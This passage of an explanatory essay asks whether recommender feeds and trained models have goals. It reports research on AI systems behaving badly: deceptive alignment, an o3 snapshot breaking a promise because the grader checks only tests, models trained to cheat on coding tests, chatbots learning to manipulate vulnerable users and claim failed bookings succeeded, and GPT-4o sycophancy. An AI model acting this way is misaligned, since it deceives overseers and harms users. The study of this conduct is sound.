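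MacDermott and colleagues also warn that their measure describes behaviour only in the conditions where it was measured. A goal that fits well there may be spurious, merely correlated with the true one, and so predict behaviour badly once conditions change. They suggest that interventions like those in *Discovering Agents* might distinguish the two, but leave this to future work. Shah raises the same objection to the intentional stance as a whole. Even if a system has so far behaved as if it wanted something, that alone is no reason to expect the same in a situation unlike any before, and jbkjr agrees that one needs further assumptions about how the system works. If what holds people's attention has never conflicted with what they like, a feed could favour either when the two first conflict. To predict which, an engineer would need to know how training shaped the model, or what the network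 is computing.

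## Goals that require a history of selection or an inner representation

Knowing how training shaped a feed and what its network computes helps predict the feed's behaviour. Many philosophers think these facts also determine whether the feed has a goal. On their accounts, two feeds could behave identically even though only one has a goal.

### What a feed is selected for

A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only pumping is its function. The philosopher Larry Wright proposed in 1973 that a thing's function is whichever of its effects explains why the thing is there. Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander tied the idea to evolutionary history, so that a trait's function is the effect for which natural selection favoured it. On this account, a diseased heart that can't pump still has the function of pumping, which is why doctors can call it defective.

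*Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (Butlin 2022) extends this to trained systems. Training a neural network preserves the settings that have the right effects and alters the others, so it can create functions in much the way natural selection does.

A feed goes through two such processes. In the feed with the cooking clip and the parking complaint, training keeps whatever settings make p(comment) accurate, which gives the model the function of predicting comments. A/B tests select for something else. If the company kept a comment weight of 10 because users who got it stayed longer in the app, the function of that weight is to lengthen sessions. If the weight also started quarrels between neighbours, the quarrels could be a side effect, like the noise of the heart. But if people stayed longer because they were quarrelling, the weight lengthened sessions by starting quarrels, and it is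 hard to deny that the tests selected for quarrels, even if nobody at the company wanted them. Sometimes the history doesn't settle which effect is the function. The new version of Kwai's feed in Brazil raised both time spent and the number of users active on day seven, and either result may have been enough for the company to keep it.

Wright's formula needs restricting. Butlin cites a counterexample from Christopher Boorse, a leak in a gas hose that persists because the gas poisons anyone who tries to repair it. The leak is there because of its effects, yet nobody would say that its function is to poison people. Software could have a similar fault, such as a bug that hides the button for reporting bugs. Butlin follows the philosopher Nicholas Shea, who counts only effects that persist through natural selection or learning from feedback. This excludes the leak, and also the bug, provided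 no test favoured the version containing it.

A harder case is the "swampman", an exact replica of a living person that forms by chance in a swamp. Suppose that a faulty disk accidentally fills with the code and weights of the two-post feed. This accidental feed also scores the complaint at 1.10 and the clip at 0.50, and no user could tell it from the original. But nobody designed, trained or tested it, so on a selected-function account it has no function and cannot malfunction. Many people think such cases refute the account. Butlin accepts that the swampman would not be an agent straight away. This kind of result is easier to accept if the question is why the feed ranks posts as it does. The original has a comment weight of 10 because that weight lengthened sessions, but the accidental feed's weight has no such explanation. The difference in history is irrelevant to predicting what either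 feed will show tonight.

Having a function is not enough to have a goal either. Butlin again uses the example of the heart, which has a function but is not an agent. On this account, the feed's functions are to predict reactions and hold attention, but it could have both functions without having either as a goal.

### Goals as inner states that guide choice

The philosopher Fred Dretske thought that something inside the system must guide its behaviour, and must have acquired that role through learning. Butlin illustrates this with a bird that learns to eat red pellets. Its visual system enters a certain state when red pellets are in view. The bird learns to peck when it is in that state, because the state correlates with red pellets and pecking then brings food. For Dretske, the state now represents the pellets, and the pecking is an action governed by thought. A thermostat also has a state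 that correlates with temperature, but a designer connected that state to the heating, so the thermostat doesn't meet the learning requirement.

A feed passes this test easily. Some pattern of activity in the p(comment) model correlates with users who argue about parking, and because of that correlation the model has learned to output a high probability when the pattern occurs. Butlin thinks the test is too lax. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, also passes it, because it learned to output "panda" in response to patterns that correlate with pandas, but it doesn't pursue any goal.

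Butlin therefore adds that the learning must be sensitive to instrumental value, meaning that the system learns to choose outputs for what they make possible later. One example is Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning in which the system keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward that will follow if it takes action a in state s. After each action it corrects the estimate in the direction of

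R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

where R is the immediate reward, γ is the discount factor and Q(s′, a′) is what the system currently expects to earn from its best option in the situation that follows.

In the earlier example of the two posts, with γ at 0.9, all estimates starting at zero and each correction made in full, the system first estimates the complaint's value at 1.10 and the clip's at 0.50. But users who saw the clip come back the next day, and the system learns that their second session is worth 1.00. The next time it tries the clip, its estimate for the clip rises to 0.50 + 0.9 × 1.00 = 1.40. The complaint stays at 1.10 because the users who see it don't return. From then on, the system shows the clip because it leads to another session. That is enough for Butlin to say that the system has a goal.

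Models that learn to predict reactions from logs don't meet this condition, because their training corrects each prediction separately. Systems for "bandit" problems generally don't meet it either. They learn which of several options gives the highest reward, but their choices don't change the situation they face next. OneRec is close to a bandit because its training ignores how a video affects what users do later. So by Butlin's standard, the feeds whose workings are best documented have functions but not goals, while a feed trained over a long horizon would have a goal.

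However, a company could train a cheaper model to imitate the rankings of a long-horizon feed. The imitation would also pass over the complaint and bring the user back. This is a commercially realistic version of the swampman case. Butlin denies that such imitations are agents, because their training took no account of later consequences and any talk of instrumental value is only an interpretation of the data they were trained to match. But a user whom both feeds bring back every evening has little reason to care which one has the goal.

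Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, gives more weight to how a system makes its choices. Dung accepts Dennett's test for a minimal kind of goal-directedness but also describes a more demanding kind. A system under habitual control has learned which actions tend to be rewarded in which situations. Under goal-directed control, it represents separately what each action would lead to and how valuable each result would be, combines the two into an expected value, and chooses the action with the highest. Psychologists distinguish the two in animals by devaluation. They might teach a rat to press a lever for food, then make the food unappealing by pairing it with illness. If the rat presses less even before it has pressed the lever again and received the unappealing food, it was pressing for the food, whereas if it carries on, it was acting from habit.

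The plainest kind of feed passes this test. Its models estimate what will follow from showing each post, its weights set how much each result counts, and its formula combines these into an expected value. If an engineer devalues comments by setting their weight to zero, the cooking clip (0.40) overtakes the complaint (0.30) at the next request. Like the rat with a habit, OneRec's generator would keep producing whatever training had made likely until someone retrained it. In this sense, there is less reason to say that the newer, more opaque system has a goal. However, engineers typed in the values that guide the plain feed's choices, so one can reasonably say that the feed is only carrying out the engineers' goal.

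Goal-directedness is one of five dimensions on which Dung compares agents. The others are autonomy, efficacy, planning and intentionality. Autonomy means starting to act without being prompted, and relying more on learning than on built-in knowledge. Efficacy means affecting the world without a person in between. Planning requires a learned sensitivity to later consequences, and intentionality requires acting for reasons, which for Dung probably involves being able to reflect on them. The two-post feed has learned much of what it uses to rank posts, but it ranks them only when a user opens the app. It puts posts on screens without anyone approving them, but can do nothing else. It doesn't plan, and it can't reflect on reasons.

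A long-horizon feed would differ mainly in planning. If it also used a model of its users to search through possible future outcomes, it might count as acting for reasons by the standard in Butlin's *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* (2023). Dung replies that calculating with outcomes is only goal-directed control, and that philosophers usually require more than this for acting for reasons.

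### Systems that keep themselves going

Other accounts start from biology. Enactivists, who think that minds arise from the activity of living bodies, hold that even simple organisms have goals because they have to keep themselves alive. A bacterium, for example, swims away from poison that would kill it. On the strictest version of this view, only a system that maintains itself has goals of its own, and any other system has only the goals that its makers or users give it.

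On this view, the feed has no goals of its own. Showing the wrong posts does it no damage, and people repair its servers and pay for its electricity. A feed that holds attention does bring in the money that pays for its servers, so one could object that it too persists by doing what it does. But the company spends that money, and it would replace the feed with one that earned more. If anything here maintains itself, the company is a better candidate than the feed.

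Self-maintenance is a doubtful test of having goals, though. A candle flame keeps itself going by melting wax and drawing in air, but it has no goals. Pacific salmon swim upriver to spawn and then die, and people go on hunger strike. If salmon and hunger strikers have goals, a goal doesn't have to help its holder survive, and it is unclear why a machine should have to maintain itself to have one. Dung also argues that a theory of agency should not rule out artificial agents from the start, since it then couldn't be used to describe how AI systems differ from one another.

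### Being optimised for something and aiming at it

A process can select for one thing and produce a creature that aims at another. Natural selection favoured our ancestors because they left descendants, and it gave people desires for sex and companionship that used to lead to descendants often enough. People still act on those desires when doing so won't produce descendants, and many use contraception.

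Evan Hubinger and colleagues made this point central to AI safety in *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019). Training searches for network settings that score well on an objective. They considered the case in which the resulting network is itself an optimiser, searching for ways to achieve an aim it acquired in training. That aim might match the objective only in the situations that training covered. In the worst case, which they called deceptive alignment, the network does what training rewards only so that its own aim survives training. In 2019 this was an argument about systems that might exist one day. In 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues described a simple mismatch in an agent rewarded for collecting a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run to the right.

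The AI safety researcher Alex Turner applied the distinction to reward. *Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) describes reward as something that changes the network, whereas textbooks describe reinforcement learning as learning to maximise reward. When a reward arrives, the algorithm makes the decisions that led to it more likely in similar situations. If someone presses a reward button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin, training strengthens the computations that recognised the rubbish and led the robot to pick it up. The robot may later learn that the button exists, but thoughts about the button did not lead to any of the earlier rewards, so training has not given the robot a motive to press it. Turner calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers getting the reward without finishing the task to finishing the task without getting the reward. He did not expect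 trained agents to be primarily reward optimisers.

Turner argues that training selects for everything that goes along with reward just as strongly as it selects for getting reward. If an agent gets a reward only on reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then training favours reaching red objects as much as getting reward. And if being selected for getting reward meant that an agent wanted reward above all, then people would want above all to spread their genes.

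If Turner is right, OneRec's generator has learned to recommend the kinds of video that previously earned a high P-Score, but does not aim at a high P-Score. The generator does not receive the score when it chooses videos, and it may well contain no representation of the score.

Turner allowed for exceptions, since training will also strengthen thoughts about reward if an agent is already having them when a reward arrives. He also left open what happens when reinforcement learning starts from a language model. This turned out to matter because a language model has read about rewards and graders before it receives its first reward. Turner has since acknowledged this and now thinks reward optimisation is more likely than he did in 2022, but he still doesn't expect it to arise spontaneously.

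### Models that side with their grader

In July 2026, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues from OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, published a relevant experiment on language models, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They asked whether a model does what its users and developers want or what earns reward from its grader, the automated process that scores its answers. The two usually coincide, so the model's behaviour doesn't show which one it is following. Telling the model that they differ doesn't work well either, because a capable model may suspect a test and act accordingly.

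The researchers changed the models' beliefs by further training. For each belief they generated about 4,600 documents, including news articles, memos and style guides. One set described a world in which the grader rewards list comprehensions, a compact way of building a list in the programming language Python. Another described OpenAI's leadership as wanting ordinary loops instead. They trained one copy of the model on these two sets, and a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. The documents described only what each party wanted and never showed a model acting on it. Reward-seeking is then the difference between two rates:

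gap = (rate of comprehensions when the grader wants them and leadership wants loops) − (rate when leadership wants them and the grader wants loops)

Both parties have to appear because, in early trials with only one, models inferred that the others shared that party's preference. A model that wrote comprehensions might therefore have been trying to please the user.

The team applied this to four snapshots from a training run of OpenAI's o3 model that included no safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the average gap in the grader's favour grew from the early to the late snapshots, whether the grader was compared with users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law. The gap changed comparatively little in documents where two of these other parties were in conflict.

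They then tested honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could finish its task only by using it. The documents described either a grader that rewards finishing the task and leaders who want honesty, or a grader that rewards honesty and leaders who want the task finished. The table gives the share of runs in which the model broke its promise.

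| Snapshot of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In one run, a late snapshot recalled that leadership would treat a broken promise as a failure, reasoned that the grader would check only whether the tests passed, and broke its promise.

The team also tested the method on two models that Redwood Research, another AI safety group, had trained to cheat on coding tests. As expected if the method works, these models favoured the grader more than the originals did. The average gap rose from 33 to 86 points in one and from 2 to 15 in the other. The team also trained models to please a particular party, and the method mostly identified the right one. The exception was a model trained to please users, which still leaned slightly towards the grader on three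 of four sets of tasks.

These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that reinforcement learning only strengthens habits and leaves a model indifferent to what is being rewarded. But they don't refute Turner's claim as stated. Højmark and colleagues call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. Turner's reward optimiser has to prefer reward to finishing the task, but in the promise experiment the grader rewarded finishing the task. The method also can't distinguish a model that wants approval for its own sake from one that wants it as a means to something else. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several motivations close to reward-seeking are at least as plausible. The finding that reward-seeking grows during training comes from a single run, tested mostly on short programming tasks.

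A recommender trained only on clicks and viewing times has not been exposed to the concept of a grader, so there is little reason to expect this kind of reward-seeking in it. There would be more reason to expect it in a recommender built on a language model, which Meta says it is moving towards.

### Looking for the goal inside the network

The o3 experiment inferred what the model represented from its behaviour. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also examined internal representations. The researchers gave GPT-OSS-20B, a language model whose weights OpenAI has published, a maze written as text and had it move one square at a time towards a goal square. Its moves became less accurate in larger and denser mazes, but not when the researchers rotated or mirrored a maze. Objects that only looked useful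 could distract it. When a maze contained a key but no door, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards the key.

The researchers then trained a small network, called a probe, to reconstruct the maze from the model's internal activity. The probe identified about 70% of the squares correctly and placed the goal, on average, within two squares of its true position. In the reconstructed maze, 82.5% of the model's moves were the best available. Of the moves that were mistakes in the real maze, 57.9% would have been correct in the reconstructed one. Many apparent failures to pursue the goal could therefore have resulted from errors in the model's representation of the maze, but a purely behavioural measure would still count them against the model.

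However, the reconstruction was no better a guide to the model's moves than the real maze, in which about 87% of the moves were the best available. The researchers also altered the model's internal activity to see whether its moves would change. Altering single layers at the positions the probe had read from had no effect. The moves changed only when the researchers altered all layers at once, and only at certain other positions. Arghal and colleagues thus found information about the goal inside the model, but did not establish that this information guides its choices, which accounts like Dretske's require.

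Anthropic's tests of its model Claude Fable 5, which Højmark and colleagues summarise, provide stronger causal evidence. Suppressing the model's internal representation of a grader changed its behaviour and lowered the reward it earned in training. The representation therefore helped guide the model's behaviour, although representing a grader is not the same as wanting to please it. A similar test on a feed would require engineers to find activity inside the system that represents a user staying in the app, suppress it, and see whether the parking complaint moves down the feed.

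### From goals to welfare

If a feed did want something, getting it might be good for the feed. Desire-satisfaction theories of welfare hold that a person's life goes better when what they want happens, whether or not they feel anything as a result. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, combine leading theories of welfare with leading theories of belief and desire, and conclude that some existing AI systems plausibly have wellbeing. They have in mind language agents, which are language models with added abilities to observe, remember and plan. *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025) compares what models say they prefer with what they do, on the assumption that satisfying preferences may be robustly connected to welfare even in AI.

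Feeds are not language agents, but the argument seems to cover them too if one adds Dennett's test for desire. Suppose a feed wants comments simply because assuming that it does predicts its behaviour well. Then each angry reply to the parking complaint makes the feed better off, and a large platform could produce an enormous amount of welfare by keeping neighbours arguing. Most people would reject one of the premises rather than accept this conclusion.

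One option is to deny that the feed has desires. Critics of Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini doubt that even language agents have desires, given how these agents are built and what they produce, and a weighted sum of predictions is a much weaker candidate. Another option is to say that only some desires count towards welfare. Many desire theorists already exclude certain compulsions, since satisfying them may do a person no good. *AI Welfare and the Problem of Genuine Desire* points out that requiring genuine desires to be connected to experience could rule out welfare in systems that are not conscious.

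Veit (2026), in *Is consciousness required for AI welfare?*, argues that sentience should remain a requirement for moral status. Dung describes this as the dominant view, though a growing number of philosophers think that some form of agency could be enough. On Dung's account, minimal goal-directedness is necessary for moral status based on agency but not sufficient, because a system can have it without its interests mattering to it. Dung takes one proposal from the philosopher Jonathan Birch, that interests matter morally if their owner can reflect on and endorse them, but a feed can't do this.

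Defenders of Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini can reply that requiring experience gives up much of what made desire theories attractive. People want things besides experiences, such as for their children to do well after they themselves have died. This is a serious point about people, and perhaps about language agents, but it is hard to apply to a ranking formula. Doubling all the weights doesn't change any ranking, so the weights can't measure how much a comment would benefit the feed. If an engineer cuts the comment weight from 10 to 1, the feed has either lost something it wanted or acquired new wants that are just as easy to satisfy, and no fact about the system seems to settle which. A feed that ran on a language model, remembered its users and planned for their return would be a more serious candidate for welfare, and the main question about it would be whether welfare requires consciousness.

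## When a system gains by changing its users

The long-horizon feed in the earlier examples gave up some engagement tonight so that the user would come back tomorrow. It treated the user's tastes as fixed, but tastes change, partly because of what a feed shows, and some are easier to serve than others. A system that plans ahead may therefore score higher by moving its users towards the tastes that keep them engaged longest. A feed that did this would provide the best behavioural evidence that it pursues means to an end, because it would be accepting a worse result now only for what that leads to later.

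### A two-visit example

Suppose the state in the decision process includes the user's tastes, and the system can show either broad or narrow content. Broad content is a mix of local posts and holds an ordinary user for 10 minutes. Narrow content consists entirely of neighbourhood disputes and holds the same user for 8 minutes, but it has a one-half chance of turning them into a narrow user, who will spend 15 minutes on disputes at the next visit.

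A system that optimises one visit shows broad content, because 10 is more than 8. A system that optimises the total of two visits compares

broad first: 10 + 10 = 20

narrow first: 8 + 0.5 × 15 + 0.5 × 10 = 20.5

and starts with the disputes. Half a minute is not much, but the advantage grows with the horizon. Over ten visits, the best plan is to keep showing disputes until the user changes, and to go back to broad content on the last visit if they haven't. It yields 136 minutes on average, against 100 for broad content throughout.

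The result also depends on how easily users' tastes change. Starting narrow benefits the system over two visits only if the chance of changing the user is above 40%, but over ten visits a first attempt benefits it if the chance is above about 4.4%. A system planning over hundreds of visits could gain from very weak effects on taste, although it would first have to detect them in noisy data.

The calculation contains only minutes, probabilities and two kinds of user, and nothing in it represents manipulation. A trained network might not even represent the two kinds of user separately. It could have learned only that long sessions tend to follow certain sequences of posts. If users with broad interests were the ones who stayed for 15 minutes, the same calculation would favour widening people's interests, which many would call education. Whether this could count as intended manipulation depends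 on what intention requires.

### Hidden tastes and user tampering

Kasirzadeh and Evans give a more general account, starting from the fact that a recommender never observes users' tastes directly. In their example, two students, Alice and Bob, have each clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice is interested in politics, but Bob clicked because his friends were in the photographs. The system has identical records for both, yet Alice is more likely to read the next article, which is about federal politics. The model therefore needs a hidden variable for the user's real interests. Recommendations can change this variable, which in turn affects what the user does later.

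With the variable included, there are two causal routes from a recommendation to a reward:

recommendation → recorded behaviour → reward

recommendation → user's interests → later behaviour → later reward

Designers want the system to use the first route. The second gives it a possible incentive to change the user. Kasirzadeh and Evans call "user tampering" learnable if changing someone's interests would raise the expected reward. By their definition, a trained policy exploits user tampering if, in at least one situation, it recommends something different from what the same training would have produced in a world where recommendations couldn't affect interests.

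The two-visit system meets this definition. If tastes were fixed, starting with disputes would yield 8 + 10 = 18 minutes, so the system would start with broad content. It starts with disputes only because they can change the user. An advantage of the definition is that it does not mention intentions or inner representations. But the comparison it requires is practical only in simulation, because nobody can retrain a real platform's feed on people whose interests never respond to it.

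Kasirzadeh and Evans ran such a simulation. A system recommended 30 political articles in a row, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and earned a reward for each click. A "strong left" user began with a 0.4 chance of clicking on left-wing articles and 0.1 for the others. Articles from the opposing side made users keener on their own side, an effect based on studies of polarisation. The researchers capped click probabilities at 0.75 and trained the system by Q-learning on five such users, ranging from strong left to strong right.

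With left-wing users, the system learned a strategy in three phases. For most of the first quarter, it tested centrist and left-wing articles to identify the user. In the second quarter it mainly recommended right-wing articles, which got few clicks but pushed the user further left. In the second half it recommended left-wing articles, which the user was now more likely to click on. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It couldn't shift the centrist user's views, so it recommended what that user already liked. The same phases appeared with users whose profiles were not used in training.

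The simulation shows that a standard algorithm finds and uses a polarising effect when there is one. It doesn't show that real users respond in this way, because the researchers built the effect in. A crude alternative, which recommended at random for ten articles and then stuck with the most successful source, earned similar rewards. Kasirzadeh and Evans find it worrying that training kept settling on the tampering policy even though a much safer one was nearly as good. The small difference in reward also suggests that a company in this position could give up tampering without losing much.

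Designers could remove a system's incentive to change its users by estimating users' interests at the start and rewarding the system only for clicks that people with those interests would have made. But someone who later became interested in politics for their own reasons would keep getting a feed based on their old interests. Kasirzadeh and Evans conclude that designers need a way to distinguish changes the system caused from changes that would have happened anyway.

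### Putting a price on changed tastes

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, proposed a way to estimate, before a recommender reaches any users, how it would change their preferences. A platform would train a model on records of what people saw and chose, then use it to simulate how preferences would develop under the new recommender. It would compare the result with the preferences people started with and with those they would develop if recommendations were random, which stands in for having no recommender.

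They tested this on simulated users whose tastes were points on a circle. The users' tastes started at around 130 degrees. If their tastes moved to certain other parts of the circle, the users made more predictable choices, which made them easier to engage. The table shows how valuable the chosen items were to users, judged by three sets of preferences.

| Items judged by | Short horizon | Long horizon | Long horizon with penalty |
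|---|---|---|---|
| Users' preferences at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Preferences they started with | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Preferences under random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon system got 31% more engagement than the short-horizon one, but from items that would have been worth nothing to the same users at the start. A company that measured only engagement would see only the first row, where this system is the best of the three. The third system, which was trained to do well on all three rows, kept users much closer to both baselines but got 30% less engagement than the unpenalised long-horizon system and about 8% less than the short-horizon one.

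A real platform can't look up its users' true preferences, so the researchers repeated the test using only the model learned from records. The penalty still worked, but the learned model overrated the unpenalised system, giving it a total of 8.91 for the three rows when the true total was 6.33. A platform relying on such a model might rank its options correctly and still underestimate how much it was changing people.

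Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they chose a setting in which a long-horizon system would act on its incentive, and that real preferences are more complicated. The baselines are also debatable. If a feed introduces someone to jazz and they come to love it, the method counts the change as a departure from both their starting preferences and their "natural" ones. The researchers accept these false alarms because they think listing a few changes that are probably harmless is easier than defining harmful ones.

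### How selection brings the incentive back

The short-horizon system in the table also changed its users, though less. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) showed that a short horizon does not necessarily remove the incentive to change people. Auto-induced distributional shift happens when an algorithm changes the data it will later receive. A news recommender can do this by altering readers' interests, or by driving away the readers whose clicks are hard to predict. The incentive is present whenever such a change would improve the system's results. It stays hidden if the training method gives the system no way to learn that the change helps, and a short horizon is meant to keep it hidden.

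They tested this with a game that a learner plays against its own previous move:

| Previous move | Reward for cooperating now | Reward for defecting now |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperated | 0 | 0.5 |
| Defected | −1 | −0.5 |

Defecting always earns half a point more than cooperating in the current round but lowers the next round's reward by one point. Constant defection therefore averages −0.5 points per round, compared with 0 for constant cooperation. A learner that counts only the current round's reward (γ = 0) should still defect, and ordinary learners of this kind did.

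The researchers then added an outer loop that ran many learners side by side and periodically replaced the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best-performing fifth. Many learners now came to cooperate, especially in large populations. None of them looked ahead, but those that happened to cooperate collected more points over several rounds, so the outer loop copied them.

Even without an outer loop, a Q-learning system with γ set to 0 kept cooperating 80 to 90% of the time in three of five runs. Because it usually repeated its last move, it mostly saw the results of cooperating just after it had cooperated, and of defecting just after it had defected. This made cooperating look better than it was. Setting the horizon to zero in the code therefore doesn't guarantee short-horizon behaviour.

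Krueger and colleagues also built a toy news site. Showing readers a topic increased their interest in it, and readers who disliked the top story visited less often. Adding the outer loop made the recommender accurate sooner, but also changed readers' interests faster and further. Among recommenders that were more than 60% accurate, those trained with the loop caused more change than equally accurate ones trained without it. The researchers had designed the readers to change in any case, so the finding is that selection increased the change.

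A/B testing is a slower version of such a loop, run by people. Suppose a company compares two short-horizon versions of the feed in the two-visit example, and one happens to overrate disputes for new users. After one visit, this version is behind by 8 minutes to 10. After two visits, it is ahead by 20.5 minutes to 20. That 2.5% gain is far larger than the 0.37% rise in time spent in Kwai's week-long test, so the company would probably keep this version, though nobody had set out to change users' tastes.

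This works only because each user stays with the same version throughout, so the version that changed them also gets the benefit. Krueger and colleagues propose moving learners between environments during training, so that when one learner changes its environment, another gets the benefit. This nearly eliminated the problem in the games but did not work on the toy news site. On a real platform, the equivalent would be to reshuffle users between versions during a test. But the company could then no longer see whether people came back because they had been satisfied, and finding that out is a good reason to run long tests.

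### Do real feeds move tastes or follow them?

All these results come from simulations in which researchers decided beforehand how tastes respond. In real data, a system that changes people can produce the same averages as one that finds out what they already like. Suppose narrow content never changes anyone, but half the users liked disputes all along. Shown disputes on their first visit, they stay for 15 minutes and everyone else leaves after one, so the average is 8. On the second visit the system shows disputes to those who stayed and broad content to the rest, for an average of 12.5. The total is again 20.5 minutes. Researchers could tell the two cases apart by looking at individual sessions, because in this second case nobody's first visit lasts 8 minutes.

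A field experiment on a large short-video platform shows how easily the two could be confused. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) studied a campaign of short videos in which celebrities told people to go to bed. For a random group of users, the platform boosted these videos between 1 and 5 a.m. During the campaign week, this group's late-night use rose by 14.75% and its total use by 2.18%, and engagement remained higher for weeks after the boost ended.

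Luo and colleagues argue that many users were already interested in celebrities before they saw the videos. The recommender had underestimated this interest and so rarely showed such videos, which left it with little data to correct the estimate. The campaign supplied that data, and the recommender then showed more celebrity content. On this account, the campaign changed the system's estimate of users' tastes without changing the tastes themselves. The episode also shows that the feed's tendency to raise engagement was strong enough to make a campaign against late-night use increase that use.

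Most research on whether feeds steer people has been about politics. In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube’s recommender system using counterfactual bots*, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2024) tried to separate the recommender's influence from the user's choices. They took the viewing histories of 125 people, many of them heavy viewers of far-right channels, and had four automated accounts watch the first 60 videos of each history. One account then watched what the person had watched next. The other three followed recommendations. One clicked on the top video in the sidebar, one on a random video from the sidebar and one on a random video from the homepage.

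The accounts that followed recommendations ended up with less partisan videos than the real people had chosen, and the difference was largest for the heaviest far-right viewers. Their videos also didn't become more extreme the longer they continued. In a second experiment, accounts with a far-right history switched to moderate videos. Far-right recommendations disappeared from the sidebar after 30 to 40 videos, though a few still appeared on the homepage after 90. Hosseinmardi and colleagues conclude that since YouTube changed its algorithm in 2019, what people watch has mostly reflected their own preferences.

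This is good evidence against the claim that YouTube leads people step by step to extreme videos. It is weaker evidence about whether YouTube changes tastes, because an automated account has no tastes to change. The real people in the comparison had already been using YouTube, possibly for years. If its recommendations had helped form their preferences, the method would still attribute all their choices to those preferences.

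Newer audits suggest that the answer varies by topic. In *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok*, Pecher, Tuna and colleagues (2026) ran 68 accounts, using a language model to select which videos to watch in full, like and bookmark. TikTok moved accounts interested in topics such as vaccines and climate change towards neutral videos, which in this study were about cooking, but it reinforced an interest in US politics. It generally recommended videos that agreed with an account's stance, though on US politics it also drifted towards left-leaning ones. Several earlier studies had found a push to the right, and Pecher and colleagues think that events in the country may explain the difference. These accounts also had fixed tastes, so the audit shows only how TikTok responds to an existing interest, not whether it creates one.

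Experiments with people can test whether recommendations change users' attitudes. In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a copy of YouTube and ran four experiments with 8,883 participants, on gun control and the minimum wage. In three of them, some people got recommendations that mostly agreed with the video they had just watched, and others got an even mix. The slanted recommendations affected what people watched and for how long, but had no detectable effect on their political attitudes. But each session lasted only 15 to 30 minutes, and Liu and colleagues say they cannot rule out effects of long exposure or on small, vulnerable groups.

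A longer experiment did find an effect. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, paid 4,965 American users of X to use either the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. People who moved from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one used X more, and their views on policy and current events became more conservative, by 0.12 standard deviations on a combined index. Their party allegiance did not change. People who moved in the opposite direction showed no comparable change. The researchers told PsyPost (2026) that the effects on opinions were small by the usual conventions, but had appeared after just seven weeks, while people have been using such feeds for years.

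The lack of any reversal matters. The algorithm promoted conservative activists, and some users began to follow them and kept doing so when the algorithm was off. For people newly moved to the algorithmic feed, even a chronological feed would then have contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts. Gauthier and colleagues caution that people who had chosen the chronological feed may differ from the rest in ways the study couldn't measure. But if their explanation is right, the feed changed its users in a way that continued to shape what they saw, as the decision process describes.

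This doesn't show that the feed changed people's views because the change would raise later engagement. Twitter's 2023 formula weighted predicted reactions to individual posts, so it would have ranked them the same way even if no user could ever change their mind. By Kasirzadeh and Evans's definition, that is influence without tampering. Selection through A/B tests could have favoured the influence, but only if users with more conservative views also used X more, which the experiment wasn't designed to show. The field evidence is therefore much stronger for the first part of the simulated story, that feeds can change people, than for the second, that they do so because it raises later engagement.

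### Chatbots trained on approval

A chatbot has more scope than a feed to influence its users, because it writes the content and can adapt it to one person. Krueger and colleagues pointed out in 2020 that training on human feedback creates the same incentive to change users, since one way to get better ratings is to make people easier to please.

Marcus Williams and colleagues tested a related danger in 2024, in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained a small language model by reinforcement learning on approval from simulated users. In a therapy setting, it learned to encourage some users' harmful habits, and in a booking setting, it learned to claim that failed bookings had gone through. When only 2% of the simulated users were susceptible to manipulation, the model learned to recognise them and behaved properly with everyone else, so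 a check on average behaviour could easily have missed the problem. Adding safety training, or having another model filter out bad answers, helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others. The experiment is mostly about exploiting weaknesses that users already have, and doesn't show a model planning over months to create them.

A milder case occurred in a real product in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model within days because the model had become excessively flattering. The company said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had helped weaken the signal that kept flattery in check. Using A/B tests to choose between versions also rewarded approval, and the tests did not reveal the problem because the people who tried the new version seemed to like it.

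Flattery can also change the person who receives it. In experiments that Myra Cheng and colleagues reported in 2025, about 1,600 people consulted a chatbot about personal conflicts. Those who got flattering answers became more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to make up with the other person. They also rated the answers more highly and were more willing to use the chatbot again. As in the two-visit example, the users changed and became more likely to return. The experiments don't establish that the change makes people more likely to return, since they may simply enjoy being agreed with.

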